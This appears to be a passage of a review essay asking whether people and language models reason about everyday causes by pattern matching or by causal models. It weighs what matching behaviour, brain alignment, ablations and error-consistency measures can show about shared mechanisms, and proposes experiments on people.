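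In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether people's behaviour shows that their minds use symbols. They argue that it no longer does, because networks combine ideas about as well as people when researchers judge both by the same standards. People also take shortcuts that a strict symbol system wouldn't, and networks trained to imitate people capture these shortcuts better than purely symbolic models do. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks are still less compositional than people, but think the gap is smaller than ever. In their view, symbols describe the problems minds have to solve, such as following a grammar, and networks describe how minds solve them.

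Griffiths and colleagues could be right that behaviour doesn't reveal symbols, and Goodale and Mascarenhas could still be right that systematicity needs explaining. Li and Webb's results suggest one possible explanation. If learners of many designs develop separate roles and fillers whenever their experience is varied enough, then minds that can think aRb but not bRa should be rare, because few people have such narrow experience. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a stronger explanation, because they thought such minds were impossible for people, not just rare.

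Networks also often handle new combinations badly. McCoy and colleagues note that earlier networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may build a neat structure only for the combinations it was trained on. If so, its representations would have reusable parts, but it couldn't reliably reuse them in new combinations, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn feared. It is now hard to argue that networks lack such parts altogether, but the evidence for them comes from a small group of researchers. Taylor Webb co-wrote both studies of ABA sequences, McCoy co-wrote both studies of roles and fillers, and both of them co-wrote the paper with Griffiths.

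### Why a mind might use both

Yildirim and Paul suggest that the mixture comes from a trade-off. A detailed world model takes a lot of computation, so a system should make its model only as detailed as its common tasks require. A rough model is enough to say whether spilled water will run left or right, but tracing the water's exact path takes a finer one. They expect language models to do well on problems that need only a rough world model and worse as problems need more detail.

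They proposed this but didn't test it. They cite work by Mark Ho and colleagues, who theorize that people planning a route through a maze represent only some of its walls. But a maze with fewer walls is still a world model, so this is evidence for simpler world models rather than for pattern matching.

Li and Webb's experiments come closer to testing the trade-off but only partly support it. Networks tended to learn the abstract rule when shortcuts stopped being practical, as the trade-off predicts. But when Li and Webb kept training networks with small vocabularies long after they had mastered the task, many more of their answers came to depend on the abstract rule. The shortcut still worked for these networks, so need alone can't explain the switch. The rule may have been easier to maintain once the network had found it.

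Studdiford and Lupyan think pattern matching suits everyday problems for another reason. Everyday events have many interacting causes, and their effects depend on the particular things involved, so ignoring those details seldom helps. For example, someone who assumes that the stew is on the stove will usually be right in a real kitchen. Logic and arithmetic do require people to ignore content, but people find them hard and rely on diagrams or pencil and paper. Studdiford and Lupyan know of no evidence that training with such aids improves everyday reasoning.

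A good causal model also uses the details that matter in everyday life, as with the jar and the phone. The argument therefore depends on a stronger claim, that people do better by responding to the whole familiar scene than by using details only where they affect the outcome. Studdiford and Lupyan's experiments show that content changes people's answers, but they can't show that this is an advantage. In the problems that differ only in the object, the object was meant to be irrelevant, so a reasoner who ignored it would have done best. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare how well the two strategies do on a representative sample of everyday problems.

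Studdiford and Lupyan also argue that stronger models don't improve by becoming more abstract. They suggest that these models have instead learned to form abstractions better suited to each task. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the study's main problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people. Both models resembled people less than weaker models did because they avoided common human mistakes. The researchers measured the difference in accuracy, but their explanation is conjecture, and they acknowledge that they couldn't inspect the strongest models.

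Some evidence from other tasks points the other way. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about causes in nearly the same way when the causes had meaningless names, and step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the effect of believable conclusions in Qwen3-14B. In both cases, the model's behaviour looks more abstract. It is also unclear how much the conjecture differs from the view it opposes, because forming an abstraction suited to the task sounds much like building a small world model for each situation, as Wong and colleagues proposed.

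Researchers could test the conjecture directly by looking for content-sensitive heads in DeepSeek-R1. Studdiford and Lupyan used the model through an online service, but its weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run this test. For models with private weights, researchers could check whether the gap between cities and paintings shrinks as models improve. They would need problems hard enough for the best models to get some wrong, because a model that answers everything correctly shows no gap however it reasons.

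## Does matching behaviour show a shared mechanism?

Matching behaviour is evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that the match would be unlikely without one. Studdiford and Lupyan rely on matching behaviour to infer how people reason, because they could switch off parts of language models but not parts of people. People and models gave similar answers, and models resembled people less without their content-sensitive heads. The researchers concluded that both rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday causes. The results of switching off these heads support this conclusion for models. Extending it to people requires assuming that whatever makes a model answer like a person also makes people answer that way.

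A match between model activity and brain activity also doesn't establish a shared mechanism. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disabled parts of multilingual models and tested how well the models' activity still predicted people's brain responses to language. The researchers concluded that the match depends on certain parts of the models, but they did not conclude that the brain runs the same algorithm.

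Studdiford and Lupyan also have direct evidence about people. For example, people were twice as likely to think that knocking over an empty container had made a table wet when the container was a teapot as when it was a jar. Neither can wet a table when empty, so the difference counts against content-invariant reasoning in people, whatever happens inside models. But people could make this mistake either by matching "teapot" to scenes of spilled tea, or by building a small causal model of the situation, wrongly putting tea in the pot, and reasoning correctly from there. Evidence from inside models might favour one of these explanations over the other.

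### What a resemblance is worth

Similar answers from people and models don't prove that they share a mechanism, because different processes could have produced those answers. A shared mechanism would make the answers similar, but inferring the mechanism from the similarity is invalid, like inferring that a match was struck because it lit, when a candle could have lit it. The cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin warned against this form of reasoning in a 2023 paper on inferences from neural networks to brains.

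An invalid argument can still provide some evidence, and it provides more when other explanations are unlikely. Odds make this precise:

odds of a shared mechanism, given the resemblance = odds beforehand × P(resemblance | shared mechanism) / P(resemblance | different mechanisms)

Suppose someone starts with a 25% probability (odds of 1 to 3) that people and models share a mechanism, and thinks a shared mechanism would have a 90% chance of producing the resemblance that researchers found. If different mechanisms would have had only a 10% chance of producing it, the resemblance multiplies the odds by 9, giving 3 to 1 (75%). If different mechanisms would have had a 60% chance, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, giving 1 to 2 (about 33%).

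Now suppose that the ablations leave no doubt that the models match patterns, and that if the mechanisms differ, people are as likely to match patterns as not. The probability that people match patterns is then:

P(shared mechanism) + ½ × P(different mechanisms)

This comes to about 88% in the first case and 67% in the second, whereas someone with no evidence might start from 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real limit. Better experiments on models can't raise the second figure, because it is already based on certainty about models. Only better evidence about people, or about the link between people and models, can raise it.

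There may well be a high chance that people and language models behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they can pick up people's conclusions, including the wrong ones, without the process that led to them. People and models also learn about the same world. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) raises the possibility that natural scenes are so regular that brains and vision networks may arrive at similar general-purpose representations but use them differently. Stew, for example, is usually on the stove, both in kitchens and in writing about kitchens. A person who uses a causal model but assumes by default that stew is on the stove could therefore make the same mistake as a language model that has learned which words go together.

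Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on how precisely we describe it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that two methods for sorting a list, Quicksort and Mergesort, always produce the same output. Quicksort picks an item, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger ones on the other, and repeats this on each side. Mergesort sorts each half of the list and then combines the halves. These steps differ, but both methods divide the list into parts, so on a loose description they share a mechanism. "Pattern matching" is a loose description too. It is easier to show that people and models both respond to the whole content of a problem than to show that they process it in the same way, but the easier claim also explains less.

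Murphy (2026) takes a similar position on brains in *No country for old linguists*. Murphy accepts that a match between a model and the brain can rule out some hypotheses about mechanisms, but denies that a match alone can identify the mechanism.

### Measuring a resemblance

Two systems that are usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, the share of problems on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

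expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement that researchers observe:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 71% of problems right, the average for Studdiford and Lupyan's participants. By chance, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.71² + 0.29², or about 59%, of the problems. If they agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.39. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and a κ of 1 means they get exactly the same problems wrong.

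This correction can change the conclusion. When Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image-recognition networks, κ was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another. Knowing which of these pictures people found hard was therefore almost no help in predicting which ones the networks would get wrong. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other.

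Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can go. GPT-5.2 got 87% of Studdiford and Lupyan's problems right. Someone who scored 71% could agree with it on at most 84% of the problems, because GPT-5.2 must be right on at least 16% that the person gets wrong. Chance agreement would be about 66%, so κ couldn't exceed about 0.54. By this measure, the strongest models would resemble people less closely even if all their mistakes were ones that people also make.

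Studdiford and Lupyan used a different measure, the correlation between a model's logit differences and the share of people who got each problem right. This measure takes into account how strongly a model favours an answer, but two systems can have a high correlation even if one is mostly right and the other mostly wrong. On problems about compass directions and nearby objects, such as the painting, 58% of people's answers were correct. Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, had an average logit difference of −7.3, so it strongly favoured the wrong answers. With distant places such as cities, people's accuracy rose to 64% and the model's average rose to −2.5. Both did better with distant places, which raises the correlation, but the model still systematically favoured the wrong answers, while people were right more often than not.

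The level of the comparison also makes a large difference. Studdiford and Lupyan used 11 categories of problem, each with questions about outcomes and about causes. Across the averages for these 22 groups, the correlation between Gemma 4 12B and people was 0.89. Group averages could match simply because some kinds of problem are harder for any reasoner. For instance, it is easier to say what happens to a cup when Ali pours water into it than to keep track of two people who are turning around.

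A match between individual problems would be the most informative, because it is harder to explain in this way, especially if the problems differ only in the object. However, this is where the evidence is weakest. For the 96 problems of this kind, the correlation was 0.40, so the model's preferences accounted for about 16% of the variation in people's accuracy. That figure includes differences between the six scenarios as well as between objects in the same scenario.

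Noise probably explains some of the missing correlation. Each participant answered 55 of the 433 main problems, so each problem had only about 18 answers on average. With so few answers, the measured share of people who get a problem right can easily be off by 10 percentage points. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials for each system, an accuracy of around 75% and a confidence interval for every estimate of κ. Studdiford and Lupyan's problems were about the right difficulty for people, but the study would need many more answers from each person to meet the recommended number of trials.

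People don't match each other perfectly either, so a fair comparison has to consider how closely they agree. In 15 of the 22 groups, Gemma 4 12B's answers correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as participants' answers correlated with each other. This is some of the study's best evidence that the model closely resembles people, although that level of agreement may be easy to match on problems where participants often disagree.

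### The dispute over Centaur

The most ambitious claim based on matching behaviour comes from Marcel Binz and colleagues, who presented their model Centaur in *Nature* in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur then predicted people's choices better than models that researchers had built for particular tasks. Binz and colleagues also reported that its internal activity matched people's brain activity more closely after the training.

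Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur is on a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They mainly argue that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, which Centaur doesn't do. They add that it could learn almost any regular pattern of choices, whether or not people show it. A serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or remembering events better as time passes, but Centaur could reproduce either pattern if its training data contained it. Orr and colleagues cite another critique, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), for tests of this kind.

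This flexibility matters because if a system would have matched the data whatever process produced them, the match isn't evidence for one process over another. But flexibility doesn't show that Centaur works differently from people, because a system that could have learned inhuman behaviour might still have learned a human process from human data.

Orr and colleagues also point out that people and Centaur didn't do the same tasks. Many of the people saw pictures or had to respond at set times, whereas Centaur read descriptions of what they had seen and done. Nobody gave people the text versions to check whether they would make the same choices. Studdiford and Lupyan avoided this problem by giving people and models the same short texts.

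Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that such claims commit the "ascription fallacy", which is to observe that a machine performs like a person and then explain its performance by the theory that explains the person's. To test how special Centaur's results were, they compared it with other language models on the two-step task, which psychologists designed to tell whether people plan ahead with a model of the task or repeat choices that were rewarded before. The other models had no training on the task and received only information about its structure, yet they predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training could also match people's brain activity closely.

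This is good evidence that Centaur's training on human choices isn't necessary for a close match. It is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism, because the other systems were language models too. If ordinary language models shared a mechanism with people, they would match people even without that training. A better comparison would include a system that almost everyone agrees works differently from people, to see whether it matches them equally well.

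Studdiford and Lupyan's inference is stronger than the one from Centaur in one respect. Nobody trained their models on people's answers to these problems, so the developers weren't aiming for the resemblance. But the models did learn from human writing, and most were further trained to respond in ways people want, so we should still expect some resemblance.

### Looking back at a sentence

Studies of language show that a close match on one measure can hide a large difference on another. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 adults reading sentences such as "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Most readers at first take "the file" to be what the suspect showed, then have to change their minds at "deserves". Adding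 "that" after "showed" removes the ambiguity, so the researchers could compare the two versions to measure how much difficulty the ambiguity caused.

One theory holds that such difficulty comes entirely from the word being unexpected. Researchers measure this by surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Less probable words have higher surprisal, and a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Timkey and colleagues obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. They worked out how surprisal related to eye movements in ordinary sentences from news and fiction, then used that relation to predict eye movements in the difficult sentences. The table shows the effect of the ambiguity at the word that resolves it, averaged over three sentence types.

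| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word, when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes jumped back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before moving past the word, when the eyes jumped back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

The models' surprisal could account for the extra reading time when readers didn't look back, but for hardly any of the rereading. Larger models did worse because they predicted smaller effects. A different mathematical relation between surprisal and reading time wouldn't help either, because reading times differed even when surprisal was similar. After words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 802 ms to move on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in ambiguous ones. Timkey and colleagues suggest that predicting words and repairing the structure of a misread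 sentence are separate processes.

Everyday causal reasoning may have a similar second stage, in which people notice and correct mistakes like the one about the painting. If people and models give similar first answers but correct them differently, comparing first answers would miss the difference. Studdiford and Lupyan recorded how long people took, but they compared models with people's accuracy, not with their response times.

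The eye-movement study is limited as evidence about models because it tested one number, the probability of the next word, and most of its models were small or old by current standards. A model's internal activity, or the steps it writes before answering, might resemble rereading more closely. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) also reports that further training can produce models whose surprisal does explain the difficulty of garden-path sentences. But that training used people's reading times, so, as with Centaur, the result shows that researchers can train a model to match people, not that the match comes from a shared process.

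### Who did what to whom

Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reported on a brain-imaging study that separates a sentence's structure from its words. In that study, *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. (The lead author is James Fodor, not the Fodor who wrote with Pylyshyn.) Some pairs of sentences used almost the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

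For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain's activity was and how similar a model's representations were. They checked whether the pairs that were most alike in the model were also the most alike in the brain. Every model did reasonably well across all the pairs, because most sentences differed in their words. But among the 918 pairs with many words in common, a model that averaged the words had a correlation of −0.20 with the brain, and five models of the type behind modern chatbots had an average correlation of −0.045. A model that kept a separate representation for each role, such as the person acting or the thing acted on, reached 0.070.

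Fodor and colleagues conclude that the language models don't represent the meaning of sentences as the brain does. The models that kept track of roles did best, which supports this conclusion. But the correlations are all small, and people's own ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain data. Since human ratings also score low on this test, a low score can't show that a system understands sentences in an inhuman way.

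The language models also had the information they seemed to lack. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences in each pair were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84. GPT-4 also supplied the role labels for the model that matched the brain best. Likewise, McCoy and colleagues could move a word from one role to another by editing GPT-OSS because the model represented roles. The brain study is therefore better evidence that language models arrange this information differently from people than that they lack it.

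Other brain studies support a shared mechanism more strongly. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel and d'Ascoli, 2025) compared 22 language models with recordings of brain activity over time. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deep layers best matched later ones. A similar order of steps is harder to explain by chance than a single match, and the result held for models with different designs.

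A match between a language model's layers and brain activity may still not reflect the same computation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested whether word prediction or information compression could explain why some layers match the brain better than others, and found that neither could. The match held across languages and models, but seemed to come mainly from a stable structure that the layers preserve, perhaps the meanings of words. The apparent match can also depend on how researchers analyse the data. Dolan describes a 2024 reanalysis of recordings that had seemed to show a very close match. It attributed much of the match to how the original researchers had divided their data, and to the tendency of each brain measurement to resemble the one before it.

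### Predicting new mistakes

The best defence of Studdiford and Lupyan's inference is that the activity of content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy even on problems that the researchers had left out, one at a time, when fitting the prediction. In eight of the 11 categories, these predictions captured differences between problems of the same kind. If a model's internal activity can predict which paintings, pots and stoves will mislead people, that is harder to explain without a shared mechanism than similar average scores between models and people.

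Their test was a modest version of this. The same scenario appeared both as a question about its outcome and as a question about its cause, so when one problem was left out, a closely related one could remain in the data. The researchers also used people's answers to set each head's weight. And in Gemma 2 27B, even randomly chosen heads contained information about what people find difficult, so a successful prediction doesn't point clearly to one mechanism.

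A more demanding test would use only the model to choose the problems. Researchers could try hundreds of objects in the problem about Ali and find those that most strongly push the content-sensitive heads towards the wrong answer. They would publish a prediction for each object before testing people. If people then made the predicted mistakes, including with objects nobody would have expected to be difficult, this would be strong evidence that models capture something specific about how people respond to content.

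Even then, a model might predict people's mistakes because both had learned from the same regularities. Researchers could get stronger evidence by using the model to predict how added details change people's answers. Suppose that telling the model the painting hangs on the outside of a lighthouse stops the content-sensitive heads from favouring the wrong answer, but telling it the painting is blue does not. If the first detail also helps people and the second doesn't, the same changes have had the same effects on both. Many such results, with details that affect the model for different reasons, would make it hard to argue that the resemblance is superficial.

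### Tests on people

The most direct way to distinguish the two accounts is to test people under conditions where they predict different results, perhaps under time pressure. If people run a content-invariant model but have time for only a few runs, hurrying them should increase mistakes about paintings and about Chicago by similar amounts. If they match a pattern first and check it afterwards, hurrying them should mainly increase mistakes about paintings, and the difference between the two topics should shrink as they get more time.

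A defender of causal models could reply that hurried people build worse models of unfamiliar scenes. Studdiford and Lupyan's procedure could be adapted to test this, because participants read each problem before pressing a key to see the two answers. An experimenter could limit reading time for some people and answering time for others. If the defender is right, plenty of time to read should remove most of the difference between Chicago and the painting, even when people have to choose quickly. The researchers already recorded reading and answering times, so they could look for this pattern in their data. That would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who choose to answer slowly may differ in other ways from those who answer fast.

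An experimenter could also train people on some objects and test them on others. For example, people could get feedback on problems about paintings until they reliably answered that turning around doesn't change what is north of Ali. People who had corrected a general model should then improve equally on vases, statues and mountains, while people who had learned a better pattern should improve most on objects that resemble paintings. The test must also include problems in which turning around does change the answer, such as whether the painting is in front of Ali, because otherwise people could succeed by always answering that nothing has changed.

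The students in Kaiser and colleagues' experiments didn't transfer their success with water to the ball, but nobody had taught them or told them that their answer about the water was right. Li and Webb's networks tended to learn an abstract rule when their training was varied. To test whether people do too, experimenters could train one group on two objects and another on fifty, with the same number of problems for each group. If the second group did much better on new objects, this would suggest that people can also learn an abstract rule when their experience makes shortcuts less useful.

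Brain recordings could show where the mistake arises. Researchers could train a decoder to distinguish "north of" from "south of" while people read about cities, then test it while they read about paintings. Wrong answers would be the most informative. If the decoder still identified the correct relation just before a wrong answer, people would have represented the structure correctly and gone wrong afterwards. If it worked for cities but failed for paintings, that would suggest the representation depended on the content, provided the decoder could identify other relations equally well for both.

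Recording brain activity isn't equivalent to switching off an attention head, because it doesn't change what the brain does. Magnetic stimulation can briefly disrupt a small area of the brain, so researchers could look for an area where disruption reduces the difference between cities and paintings without making people less accurate overall. But even a small area contains a vast number of neurons, which may represent both objects and relations, so this would be much cruder than the interventions on models.
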